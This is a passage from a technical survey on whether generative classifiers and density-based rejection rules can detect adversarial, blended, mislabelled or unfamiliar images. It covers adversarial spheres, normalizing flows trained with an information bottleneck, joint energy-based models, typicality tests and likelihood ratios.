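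An attacker can nevertheless fool the model on almost half of all inputs. Points in the inner shell lie mostly near its outer edge, so a typical one has to move about 0.096 towards the origin to enter the ball. That is a small step compared with the distance between two random points in the shell, which is about 1.55. Once inside, the point still belongs to class 0 with 99% probability, but the model's posterior for class 1 is 99.8%. The model's density is also about 576 times as high there as at the original point, so a rule that rejects unlikely inputs would not reject it.

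A two-sided threshold for each class, which also rejects inputs with unusually *high* likelihood, could catch this attack. Under class 1, a point in the ball is about 207 nats more likely than an ordinary member of that class. But we can remove this difference by replacing the outer shell with a distant ball of radius 1.066, whose volume gives ordinary members of class 1 almost exactly the same likelihood as the attacked points. No threshold on likelihood then separates the attack from normal data. The divergences do not change, because the model is still exact for class 1.

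Fetaya and colleagues asked whether the weakness comes from the model or the data. In their example, a robust classifier is easy to find. One that answers "class 0" for every point within 1.5 of the origin errs on fewer than two inputs in a million, and an attacker would have to move any other input by at least 0.4 to fool it. Robust classification is therefore possible on this data, but a small divergence does not guarantee that a model achieves it.

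The result shows that a small divergence alone does not guarantee detection in general. It does not show that photographs have the necessary geometry, in which nearly every common variant of a class is close to a rare one. It also does not explain the attacks on the CIFAR-10 flow, which was far from nearly perfect and misclassified 16% of ordinary test images.

### The adversarial-spheres argument

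For one particular dataset, Gilmer and colleagues proved something stronger. On their two concentric spheres, *any* classifier that gets a small fraction of the inner sphere wrong has a mistake close to most points on it. If the fraction is μ and the space has n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest mistake is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability μ.

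The proof starts from the known geometric result that a given amount of error is farthest from the rest of a sphere when it forms a single cap around a pole. But in high dimensions nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, so even a cap that covers 1% of the surface extends almost to the equator. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% puts the average point within about 0.10 of a mistake. Doubling that distance would require cutting the error rate by a factor of about 6,000. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks with three architectures, and all of them came close to this limit.

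They concluded that there is no hope of finding a property that distinguishes adversarial inputs, because on the spheres almost any mistake is a small step from a correctly classified point. Fetaya and colleagues objected that this does not show that detection must fail for generative classifiers. The model's density may vary across a sphere even though the true density is uniform. If the model errs because it gives the correct class too little likelihood, without giving the others more, the total likelihood falls and a threshold can catch the mistake. The two spheres also never overlap, so a model that misclassifies part of one assigns probability to combinations of input and label that never occur, which makes KL(q‖p) infinite. The counter-example from Fetaya and colleagues avoids both problems because its classes overlap and the model's density rises where it errs.

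Some evidence suggests that real images are less constrained than the spheres. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of mistakes that covers 1% of the data but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had mistakes at an average distance of only 1.3, so it was much less robust than the geometry allows. MNIST images vary mainly along a few directions, while a sphere extends equally in every direction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, therefore describes the sphere bound as a warning that is unlikely to be a full explanation of practical adversarial examples.

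A robust classifier exists even on the spheres. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that its method, which uses the regular distances between points on a sphere, needs only a modest training sample to make almost no errors there, with or without an attack. Gilmer and colleagues also found a perfect solution by training a simple quadratic network on 50 million fresh points. When they trained the same network on one million points, it made no errors in 20 million random tests, but more than half of its 500 learned coefficients were outside the range needed to rule out errors.

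### A perfect density can still rank inputs arbitrarily

The counter-example depends on a small error in the model. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) asked whether the true density, which has no such error, identifies unusual inputs. They argued that whether an object is an anomaly should not depend on how it is recorded, so a detector with unlimited data should give the same answer for two representations that contain the same information. Density does not meet this requirement, because it changes wherever a transformation stretches or squeezes space.

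This freedom is almost unlimited. Le Lan and Dinh proved that for any density that is positive everywhere on a convex region, and any continuous positive score s(x) that stays above some minimum, an invertible transformation makes the new density at each point equal to s(x). It needs to alter only one coordinate:

z_D = ∫₀^{x_D} p(x₁, …, x_{D−1}, t) / s(x₁, …, x_{D−1}, t) dt.

Where p is larger than s, the transformation stretches the last coordinate by a factor of p/s, which lowers the density to s. One could choose s to reverse the original ranking of inputs by likelihood. A constant s would make every input equally likely, which also defeats typicality tests, since these reject inputs whose log-density is far from the average. Requiring the data to follow a familiar distribution, such as a standard Gaussian, doesn't help. A second proposition shows that one can swap the densities of an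 inlier and an outlier without changing the overall distribution.

One of their illustrations uses coloured pixels. Nearly all are close to black, about one in 1,000 is white, and one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. A person would pick out the white pixels. But the near-black pixels are spread over a range of colour values 1,000 times as large, so their density is as low as that of the white ones. A density threshold therefore flags only the grey pixels.

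The argument applies to rejection but not to classification, because a change of coordinates multiplies every class's density at a given point by the same factor and so leaves the posterior unchanged. KL divergence doesn't change either, because the factor cancels in log p − log q. A change of coordinates can still alter which inputs a likelihood threshold rejects, which is another reason no bound on KL can guarantee detection by such a threshold. Pixel values are only one coordinate system, and they depend on camera settings and the method used to shrink the images.

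Le Lan and Dinh recommend making the missing assumption explicit. Dividing p(x) by the density of a "background" distribution gives a score that doesn't depend on the coordinates, but someone has to specify the background, which amounts to guessing what anomalies look like.

### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

A guarantee is possible if the class log-likelihoods change slowly from one input to the next. If moving an input by a distance ε changes each of them by at most Lε, the gap between any two classes changes by at most 2Lε. A class that leads every other class by more than 2Lε therefore remains the most likely under every attack of that size, regardless of the density model's quality. The per-image bound for Analysis by Synthesis relies on this kind of smoothness, as do certificates for some diffusion classifiers.

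The counter-example violates the assumption at the surface of the ball, where the model's log-likelihood for class 1 jumps from minus infinity to a finite value. Slightly blurring the edge would not satisfy the assumption. To go from 99% confidence in one class to 99% in the other, the log-odds must change by 9.2 nats. Over a distance of 0.1, that is an average of 92 nats per unit, so a model whose log-odds always change more slowly could not make this mistake.

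In a conditional flow, only the part of the likelihood that depends on the class has to be smooth, because the Jacobian term cancels. If two class means are again 5.2 apart, a typical image lies about 2.6 from the boundary in latent space. If the network stretches distances by at most a factor K, an attacker must change the image by at least 2.6/K to cross that boundary. Even a factor of 20 would allow attacks of size 0.13, the limit under which the CIFAR-10 flow failed.

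Smoothness prevents mistakes but does not help a threshold detect them. If no class log-likelihood can change by more than Lε, log p(x) can't either, so a successful attack may barely lower the likelihood.

Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, proposed a different set of assumptions, for discriminative models that estimate their own uncertainty. The model must classify every training point with full confidence and share every invariance of the data. For example, if rotating an input never changes its true class, rotation must not change the prediction. The model's output must also be continuous, and its uncertainty must rise quickly enough with distance from the training points and their transformed copies. Continuity then keeps predictions correct near these points, and the model is too uncertain elsewhere to make a confident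 mistake. On the concentric spheres, a model with built-in rotation invariance would need only one training point from each sphere.

They stress that they did not prove such a model exists, and for photographs nobody can list all the invariances. They came closest to one in an experiment with artificial digits, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a computationally intensive method that averages over many plausible networks. With changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, a strong gradient attack changed 14% of this model's labels, against 10% for random noise of the same size. For an ordinary network the figures were 52% and 3%. When they used dropout, an approximation that needs less computation, they found "holes" far from the data where the model was wrongly confident.

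Classifying the data perfectly would not be enough without some such condition on the space around them. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that an optimal classifier has no adversarial examples if the data cover the entire input space, but can have them if the data leave gaps, because optimality does not constrain its answers there.

### Detection is not an easier route to a guarantee

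Tramèr's reduction suggests that detecting attacks requires assumptions nearly as strong as classifying them correctly. It turns a robust detector into a slow classifier that is robust at half the distance. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. Since the reduction needs no extra data, lower bounds on the data required for robust classification also apply to detection at twice the distance. Proofs that accuracy and robustness conflict for certain tasks carry over in the same way. Results that assume limited computing power do not, because the resulting classifier is so slow.

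The guarantees researchers have obtained fit this pattern closely. On CIFAR-10, one classifier was provably robust on 39% of images at an L∞ distance of 4/255, which implies that a slow detector exists with the same figure at 8/255. A practical detector was provably robust on 37% of images at 8/255. For a detector at 16/255, the implied figure was 33% and the achieved figure was 32%. Allowing models to reject images has therefore roughly doubled the distance a proof can cover, but most images still have no proof.

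More recent work draws on cryptography. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, use it to compare detecting attacks with mitigating them. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) adds a secret string of bits and checks whether features computed with it agree with those of an ordinary network. Its detection rate was 97% to 98% against attacks that ignored the detector and 84% to 90% against two that targeted it. Those attackers knew the architecture but not the secret, so the figures do not apply to an attacker who knows both.

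## Does giving the label more weight in training help?

Giving the label more weight in training makes a flow a much better classifier, and a moderate weight also makes its class probabilities more reliable. But the extra weight does not fix rejection. On photographs, likelihood mostly became worse at detecting unfamiliar images as the label's weight rose, and a standard attack fooled every version of the largest classifier.

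### The information bottleneck

Fetaya and colleagues raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 56.8% to 83.2% by reweighting the loss. Ardizzone, Rother and colleagues (2020), in *Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification*, derived a similar weighting from the information bottleneck, a general principle for deciding what a network should keep and what it should discard. Suppose a network turns an image X into an internal representation Z, from which one predicts the label Y. Ideally, Z contains everything in the image that helps to predict the label and nothing else. The objective to minimise is therefore

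I(X,Z) − β I(Y,Z),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another, and β sets the importance of the label.

A flow seems to rule this out. It is invertible, so Z determines X exactly and the network cannot discard any information. For continuous values, the mutual information between X and Z is therefore infinite whatever the network's parameters are, so training cannot reduce it.

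Ardizzone and colleagues avoid the problem by adding a little Gaussian noise to the image before it enters the network. Z then determines the noisy image exactly but the original only approximately, so the mutual information is finite. They estimate it by using the model's own densities in place of the true ones, which gives an upper bound. If the noise has a very small standard deviation σ, the network is almost linear over that distance, and its Jacobian J determines how much it stretches the noise. The estimate becomes

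−log q(f(x)) − log |det J(x)| − D log σ + constant,

averaged over the noisy training images, where D is the number of input values. The term with σ grows without limit as the noise shrinks, but it does not depend on the network, so they drop it. By the change-of-variables formula, what remains is −log p(x), the usual loss for a flow. The label part of the objective similarly reduces to the log-posterior, which gives

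loss = −log p(x) − β log p(y|x).

An invertible transformation cannot change the mutual information between an image and its noisy version. Ardizzone and colleagues use this fact in their proofs, but they also describe the image term as encouraging the network to amplify the noise so that the original becomes harder to recover, which can mislead. Training changes only the estimate of the mutual information, which reaches the true value when the model fits the data perfectly. The objective therefore doesn't remove background, pose or texture from the representation. Apart from the noise, it is maximum likelihood with an adjustable weight on the label.

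### How the weight separates the classes

At β = 1 the objective is plain maximum likelihood. Ardizzone and colleagues point out that the loss then depends on the distance from an image to the mean of its own class, but not to any other mean. Nothing pushes the image away from the wrong classes, and the means tend to collapse together. With a larger β, the loss also pushes the image away from the wrong classes.

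Because the image term grows with the number of input values, they express the weight as γ = β/D. At γ = 1 the loss is proportional to

−log p(x) / D − log p(y|x).

This is almost the same as the reweighted loss of Fetaya and colleagues. They divide −log p(x|y) by D, and when that term is split into an image part and a label part, the total weight on the label is 1 + 1/3,072 instead of 1. One of the two CIFAR-10 flows for which a detector-aware attack succeeded on every image had therefore already been trained with almost the same objective. The higher accuracy that Ardizzone and colleagues report must come mostly from the network and other training choices.

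### Results on small photographs

The table shows their results on CIFAR-10. Calibration error combines three standard measures of how far the class probabilities differ from the actual frequency of correct answers. The last four columns give the AUC for separating ordinary test images from unfamiliar ones, using a rule that rejects images with unusually high or low likelihoods.

| Training | Accuracy | Bits per dimension | Calibration error | Rotated colours | Faint noise | Line drawings | Shrunken ImageNet |
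|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image term only | – | 4.80 | – | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Plain maximum likelihood | 38.3% | 4.81 | 12.6% | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| γ = 1 | 89.7% | 5.25 | 1.3% | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Label term only | 91.3% | 17.27 | 4.0% | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| ResNet (discriminative) | 93.5% | – | 6.2% | – | – | – | – |

Separating the class means does not by itself explain the large gain in accuracy. When Ardizzone and colleagues kept plain maximum likelihood but fixed the means apart, accuracy reached only 60%. Training with γ = 1 improves accuracy but worsens the likelihood by 0.44 bits per dimension, or about 1,350 bits per image.

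Calibration was best at γ = 1. This could help with ambiguous inputs, because a rule that rejects images with a low top probability works only if the probabilities are trustworthy. The class probabilities also became less certain on unfamiliar images. Their entropy rose by an average of 0.38, compared with 0.18 for the ResNet. On CIFAR-100, however, entropy rose more for the ResNet, by 0.60 compared with 0.50 for the balanced flow.

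Detection by likelihood shows no such benefit. Going from plain maximum likelihood to γ = 1 improved detection for rotated colours but worsened it for noise and drawings. No setting did much better than chance on the shrunken ImageNet photographs, which are the hardest test because their objects differ from CIFAR-10's but their pixel statistics are very similar.

Results on CIFAR-100 were similar. Plain maximum likelihood classified 2.1% of the images correctly, where guessing would give 1%. A flow with γ = 0.1 reached 57.4%, compared with 66.2% for a flow trained on the label term alone and 70.7% for the ResNet. The γ = 0.1 flow had the lowest calibration error of the models tested, but its AUC for detecting shrunken ImageNet photographs was 0.51, about the same as guessing.

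Images generated by a CIFAR-10 flow also suggest that a generative classifier may not learn what its classes look like. For the class "frog", the model produced only textures, so Ardizzone and colleagues inferred that it recognised frogs by texture alone. Although an invertible network must encode the whole image, it can use just part of that information to choose the class.

### A flow for ImageNet

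Mackowiak and colleagues applied the same objective to full-sized ImageNet photographs, which each have 150,528 input values and fall into 1,000 classes. The label carries about 10 bits, while their best density model needed about 390,000 bits to encode each image. They copied the design of ResNet-50, a standard discriminative network, wherever invertibility allowed, and their network used roughly twice as much computation as ResNet-50.

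They then trained versions with different label weights. Their β includes a constant scaling factor, so β = 1 does not mean plain maximum likelihood. To test detection and robustness, they applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and snow, to the test images. The corruption error summarises mistakes on these images, and lower is better.

| β | Accuracy | Bits per dimension | Mean AUC for detecting corruption | Corruption error |
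|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no label term) | – | 2.59 | 0.775 | – |
| 1 | 67.3% | 4.34 | 0.679 | 98.5 |
| 2 | 71.7% | 6.14 | 0.736 | 92.5 |
| 4 | 73.7% | 8.72 | 0.708 | 88.2 |
| 8 | 74.6% | 12.35 | 0.659 | 86.8 |
| 16 | 75.5% | 17.43 | 0.624 | 84.9 |
| 32 | 76.2% | 22.68 | 0.558 | 83.1 |
| Infinite (label term only) | 76.3% | 47.01 | 0.442 | 83.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | – | – | 78.2 |

Each increase in β raises accuracy and worsens the density fit. Going from no label term to β = 1 already worsens the fit by 1.75 bits per dimension, or about 263,000 bits per image. Detection also tends to get worse as β increases, but in the published figures it improves between β = 1 and β = 2.

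That exception is probably a mistake in the published mean. Mackowiak and colleagues also list the AUC for each kind of corruption, and these values average to the published mean for every β except β = 1, where they average 0.756, not 0.679. With the corrected mean, detection falls with each increase in β. They chose β = 2 as the most robust classifier because it combined good detection with reasonable accuracy. After the correction, β = 1 would be slightly better at detection, but its accuracy is 4.4 percentage points lower.

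The AUC also varied widely between corruptions. At β = 2, it was about 0.95 or higher for noise, fog and reduced contrast, but 0.44 for changed brightness and 0.31 for snow. An AUC of 0.31 means that the model usually scored snowy images as more typical than clean ones.

Modelling the image did not help the flow classify corrupted photographs. Every version of the flow made more mistakes on them than ResNet-50, and the comparison was no more favourable to the flow after adjusting for its lower accuracy on clean images. However, the flow's class probabilities became more uncertain on corrupted images than ResNet-50's did.

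For β up to 4, the features at a given position responded mainly to a patch about 64 pixels wide, almost the narrowest possible with this architecture. The patch widened at higher β. Mackowiak and colleagues suggest that local detail may matter more than structure across the whole image for estimating likelihood, which fits the evidence that class-irrelevant detail dominates the likelihood.

### Attacking the ImageNet flow

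The experiment used the Carlini–Wagner attack against the flow on 200 test images, each with a randomly chosen wrong class as the target. A detector-aware version also tried to move the image's log-likelihood to the median of the training data, where the two-sided rule would be least likely to flag it. The table gives the results for attacks that needed only a narrow lead for the target class. "Weak" and "strong" refer to how heavily the attack weighted evading detection.

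| β | Size of change relative to ResNet-50 | Confidence in the wrong class | AUC, detector ignored | AUC, weak evasion | AUC, strong evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 100% | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 100% | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 96% | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 72% | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 1.0 | 65% | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 32 | 1.0 | 59% | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
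| Infinite | 0.9 | 61% | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.53 |

The attack that ignored the detector succeeded on every image for every model in the table. Mackowiak and colleagues conclude that fooling the flow takes changes about twice as large as fooling ResNet-50, but this holds only for the lowest label weights. The difference disappears by β = 16.

At β = 1, detection still partly worked against attacks designed to evade it. The AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.75, and the strong attack needed changes almost twice as large as the ordinary attack did. At β = 2, the preferred version, the AUC fell to 0.37, so attacked images usually scored as more typical than real ones.

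Even 0.75 may overstate the protection. The CIFAR-10 flows also looked well defended against the Carlini–Wagner attack, but the boundary attack broke them. Mackowiak and colleagues report no boundary attack on the ImageNet flow, so its detection scores come from the kind of attack that failed to expose the weakness in the CIFAR-10 flows.

The altered images had lower contrast overall, which raises the likelihood, as it does for blends of two photographs. This increase seems to have offset the effect of the adversarial noise.

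The posterior would not have revealed the attacks at low β either. The versions with β = 1 and β = 2 gave the wrong class a probability of almost 1, even though the attack's objective did not require high confidence. Mackowiak and colleagues found that simply making the change smaller moved the image into a region where the model was more confident. In this respect, they considered generative classifiers more vulnerable than ResNet-50, whose average confidence in the wrong class was 67%.

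### Pictures of ambiguous and abnormal inputs

Mackowiak and colleagues also used the latent space to explain individual decisions. They plotted an image as a point relative to the means of its two most probable classes. In one example, the model is uncertain because the point lies where the two class clusters overlap, so the image fits both classes. In another, the uncertainty arises because the point is far from both clusters and the image fits neither class.

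The latent means also reflect how similar the classes are. "Tabby cat" and "tiger cat" lie so close together that the model's expected uncertainty when choosing between them averages 20%. Similar classes can also overlap in heatmaps that divide the prediction among regions of the image. For a photograph of a dog with a football, two dog breeds compete for the same region, while the ball has its own.

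These pictures are selected examples, so they don't show how often ambiguous images, or ordinary ones, fall between clusters. The latent-space plots show distances only within the space spanned by the means of the five most probable classes, and they omit the Jacobian term. An image could therefore look normal in the plot and still have an unusual likelihood, or the reverse.

### Does the extra weight address the cause?

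Mackowiak and colleagues argue that a generative model can classify almost as well as a discriminative network and also provide a density, better-calibrated probabilities and a way to inspect its decisions. They call generative classifiers a promising basis for further work, but acknowledge that earlier claims that these models are immune to attacks and perform better on altered data do not hold on ImageNet.

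The sceptical reading is stronger for rejection by likelihood. The label term depends only on differences between the class log-likelihoods of training images, so it can be small even if an image between two classes has a high likelihood under both. Only the image term trains the overall density p(x), and raising β reduces its relative influence. More label weight can therefore improve the posterior without helping the marginal rule reject blends. Neither study of information-bottleneck flows repeated the experiment with blended photographs, so this prediction is untested for their models.

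Wrong labels pose a similar problem. Both studies used label smoothing to stop the class means from drifting apart. With ten classes and their smoothing factor of 0.05, the label term is smallest when the correct class leads every other class by about 5.3 nats. That gap is far too small for a likelihood threshold to detect in photographs.

### Hybrid models

The hybrid model of Nalisnick and colleagues combines a flow with a linear classifier and puts a weight λ on the image term. It rejects an image that is less likely than every training image, with an optional margin. For a rejected image, the model returns the overall class frequencies instead of a prediction.

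When trained on MNIST with λ = 0.01/D, the model had an error rate of 0.73%, close to the 0.67% of the same network without an image term. Its bits per dimension were 1.83 for digits and 5.84 for letters from NotMNIST. Its answers on the letters had an average entropy of 2.30 nats, the same as a uniform guess among ten classes, so the rule rejected practically all the letters. Without the image term, the likelihoods of the two datasets overlapped heavily.

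Nalisnick and colleagues also trained on SVHN house numbers and used CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data. With λ = 1/D, the model needed 2.40 bits per dimension for house numbers and 6.16 for CIFAR-10. Its average entropy on CIFAR-10 was 1.68 nats, compared with 2.14 for a model with ten times the image weight. If these figures include the rejection rule, as those for MNIST do, the first model cannot have rejected every photograph, because both models would then have given the same answer throughout. Setting the threshold by the least likely training image may explain this, since one very odd image is enough to make the rule lenient.

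The choice of datasets also made the test easier. CIFAR-10 photographs contain more varied detail than house numbers, so a flow trained on house numbers tends to give the photographs low likelihoods. Flows fail in the opposite direction: those trained on CIFAR-10 usually give house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 photographs. Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledged that, because of such failures, their rule "is not guaranteed to work in all settings". *Hybrid Models for Open Set Recognition* (2020) cites the same weakness and uses a different design, in which a shared network supplies features to both the classifier and the flow.

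### Joint energy-based models

JEM, the method from *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, gets both terms from one ordinary classifier. To train the density, it repeatedly generates images by following the gradient of the model's log-density with added noise, then adjusts the network to raise the density of real images and lower that of the generated ones. This directly corrects the density where it is too high, including far from the training data.

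With this, rejection by likelihood worked better than it did for flows, but the classifier's confidence was usually a better score than likelihood. The table shows the AUC for models trained on CIFAR-10.

| Model | Score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-conditional Glow | Likelihood | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| JEM | Likelihood | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| JEM | Largest class probability | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
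| Wide-ResNet (discriminative) | Largest class probability | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.62 |

JEM's largest class probability detected out-of-distribution images better than its likelihood did on all three datasets, as it did on interpolated images. The discriminative Wide-ResNet did better than JEM on SVHN, slightly worse on CIFAR-100 and much worse on the face photographs in CelebA. JEM's clearest advantage was calibration. On CIFAR-100 its confidence matched its accuracy almost perfectly, while an ordinary classifier with the same architecture was badly overconfident. However, JEM was less accurate, at 72.2% against 74.2%.

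JEM's likelihood looked less useful as a rejection score in later tests. Any classifier's class scores define an unnormalised density in the same way, even if it wasn't trained to model one. *Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps of Joint Energy-based Models* (2022) reports that JEM and its successor JEM++ detected unfamiliar images less well than a standard classifier when all were scored by log p(x). Three related models trained without data augmentation (random changes to the training images) did better than JEM and JEM++, so at least part of the difference may come from the training procedure rather than from modelling the density.

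The evidence on attacks is also mixed. *JEM++* (2021) found that JEM and JEM++ were about equally robust to a standard gradient attack, more so than an ordinary classifier but less so than a network trained on attacked images. *An Algorithm for Out-Of-Distribution Attack to Neural Network Encoder* (2020) failed to turn random noise into images that JEM would accept, possibly because JEM generates similar images during training and learns to give them a low density.

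More recently, *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) added adversarial training to energy-based models. It reports 90.4% accuracy on ordinary images and 68.8% robustness to attacks, which it describes as better than the best adversarial training alone. The model also generates more realistic images than JEM by a standard measure. The paper checks for gradient masking and finds, for example, that robustness falls as the permitted change grows, as expected if gradients aren't masked. One model can therefore combine accuracy, robustness and image generation better than the early flows suggested. But the robustness figure measures correct classification, and the gain over JEM came from training on attacks, not from using likelihood to reject them.

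## Do other rejection rules, or densities over learned features, work better?

Other rejection rules and densities over learned features work better on images of unfamiliar things, where pixel likelihood often did worse than chance. But no single score works reliably for the harder cases of blended, wrongly labelled and perturbed photographs, and a density over a trained network's features is vulnerable to attack because the network is.

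### Why an image can be too likely

The smallest change is to keep the likelihood but reject images at both ends of its range. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, based such a test on the "typical set", which contains the outcomes whose −log p(x) is close to its average H:

|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε.

A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions shows why the upper end matters. If its centre represents a uniformly grey image, that image has the highest density of all, 1,536 nats above the average sample in log-density. The standard deviation of the samples' log-density is only about 39 nats, so the grey image is 39 standard deviations above the average, and the model would practically never generate it. Nearly all samples lie in a thin shell at a distance of about 55 from the centre. A one-sided threshold accepts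 the grey image, while the two-sided test rejects it. The two-sided test would also reject the midpoint between two samples, whose log-density is almost 20 standard deviations above the average.

Real flows are much less sensitive, because the log-likelihoods of CIFAR-10 photographs have a standard deviation of roughly 1,260 nats. A rise of 768 nats would be only 0.6 standard deviations, and the rise for interpolated images was smaller still. The class-conditional Glow's likelihood separated real from interpolated images with an AUC of 0.45, which corresponds to a shift of about 0.18 standard deviations if both groups are normally distributed with the same spread. A two-sided test that rejects 1% of real photographs would then reject about 1.1% of interpolated images.

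A two-sided test on the length of the log-density's gradient might do better, since interpolated images almost always had shorter gradients than real ones under the same Glow model.

Like the marginal rule, the test cannot detect a wrong label. Applying it to p(x|y) would hardly help, because the label changes the likelihood of a photograph so little. The test's upper limit adds a condition that perturbed images must meet, but attacks on the ImageNet flow met it by steering the likelihood towards the median.

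### Testing a batch instead of an image

In their main experiments, Nalisnick and colleagues applied the test to batches of M images, comparing each batch's average −log p(x) with the average over the training set. They set the threshold so that 99% of same-sized batches drawn from held-out images passed. The table shows the share of unfamiliar batches that the test rejected for several Glow models. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing.

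| Training data | Unfamiliar data | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |

The test wrongly rejected at most 2% of familiar batches in these cases. It easily detected batches of ten house-number images, which usually get higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 photographs.

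Averaging over M images reduces the random variation by a factor of √M, so a small shift becomes visible in a large enough batch. This is useful for checking whether a whole stream of data has changed. But a classifier usually has to decide about each image separately, and one attacked photograph among many normal ones would barely move the average. With the shift of 0.18 standard deviations estimated above, even a batch made up entirely of blends would need about 210 of them for the test to reject it half the time.

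The test misses some differences even in large batches. With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it rejected only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches at M = 150. With a Glow trained on CelebA faces, the average likelihood of CIFAR images was closer to the training average than that of held-out faces, so no threshold could reject the CIFAR images without also rejecting the held-out faces.

The result also depends on the density model, so a typicality test that works with one model may fail with another. With a variational autoencoder trained on Fashion-MNIST, the test rejected 99% of NotMNIST batches at M = 2, but with a PixelCNN trained on the same data it rejected only 1% at M = 25.

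### Dividing out the background

A likelihood ratio tries to remove class-irrelevant detail from the score. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, assumed that an input consists of two independent parts, a background x_B and a meaningful part x_S, so that p(x) = p(x_B) p(x_S). They trained a second model, p₀, to capture only the background and used the score

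log p(x) − log p₀(x).

If both models predict the background equally well, its contribution cancels and only the meaningful part remains.

The second model has the same architecture as the first but is trained on damaged images. In each image, Ren and colleagues replaced a random share of the pixel values, typically 10% to 20%, with other values. This is meant to destroy object shapes while preserving general statistics. They could also penalise large network weights to stop the second model from learning too much detail.

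They tested the method on images with PixelCNN++ and on short bacterial DNA sequences with a recurrent network, which predicts each letter from those before it. The table gives the AUC for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Its last column shows results for the Mahalanobis score, a distance between a classifier's internal features.

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Likelihood | Likelihood ratio | Posterior entropy | Mahalanobis score |
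|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.089 | 0.994 | 0.746 | 0.942 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.095 | 0.930 | – | – |
| Known bacteria | Bacteria discovered later | 0.626 | 0.755 | 0.634 | 0.525 |

The likelihood of a Fashion-MNIST or MNIST image correlated strongly (0.85) with its share of black pixels. Digits have more black background than clothes, so they received higher likelihoods. The likelihood of a DNA sequence similarly depended on its share of the letters G and C, which varies widely between bacteria. The ratio was much less sensitive to that share.

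These gains depend on a suitable background model. Ren and colleagues chose the amount of damage using other unfamiliar data, such as greyscale CIFAR-10 images for the SVHN test, though they report that simulated unfamiliar data can also serve. Le Lan and Dinh wanted researchers to state this kind of assumption about anomalies openly. The gains also depend on how the models generalise. An ideal classifier trained to tell real images from damaged ones would compute the same ratio, but the one Ren and colleagues trained scored 0.455 on the clothing test, slightly worse than chance.

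They define an unfamiliar input as one whose class the model has never seen. This excludes blends, wrong labels and perturbed images of known classes, and the experiments do not cover them. For blends, the ratio should cancel some of the advantage of low contrast, since smooth images are easier for both models to predict. It may not cancel all of it, because a model trained on damaged pixels makes less precise predictions and gains less from smoothness. The ratio also cannot detect an annotator's mistake, because it does not use the label. An attacker could search for an image that lowers the wrong class's log-likelihood gap while keeping the ratio high, as with any other differentiable score.

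Choosing a different background leads back to a familiar quantity. If one divides the class-conditional likelihood by the marginal likelihood, Bayes' rule gives

log p(x|y) − log p(x) = log p(y|x) − log p(y).

With equal priors, this is the log-posterior plus a constant, so it can check a supplied label but not whether the image is normal.

### What posterior entropy can flag

Posterior entropy, −Σ p(y|x) log p(y|x), is high when the classifier spreads probability evenly across classes. It can flag a digit that fits two classes, or a blended photograph if the model splits probability between classes for that image. Like any score based only on the posterior, it misses an abnormal input that fits one class much better than the others, and a perturbed image that the attacker has pushed well past the decision boundary. An annotator's wrong label does not change the entropy, although the posterior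 of that label may be tiny.

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) showed the difference with five networks trained on one-dimensional data. All five had high entropy in the two ambiguous regions, where both labels occurred. In a gap without training data, entropy could take almost any value, depending on the network, and the networks often predicted different labels.

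Training several networks and averaging their predictions, which researchers call a deep ensemble, helps to separate the two causes of uncertainty:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the networks + disagreement between them.

Ambiguous inputs raise the first term on the right, and unfamiliar inputs raise the second. The equation also shows why one network's entropy is unreliable. If the average prediction is equally uncertain for two inputs, but the networks disagree more about the less familiar one, their average entropy must be lower on that input, so at least one network is more certain about it than about the other. An ensemble avoids relying on a single network but needs several times the computation.

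### Gaussian densities on a classifier's features

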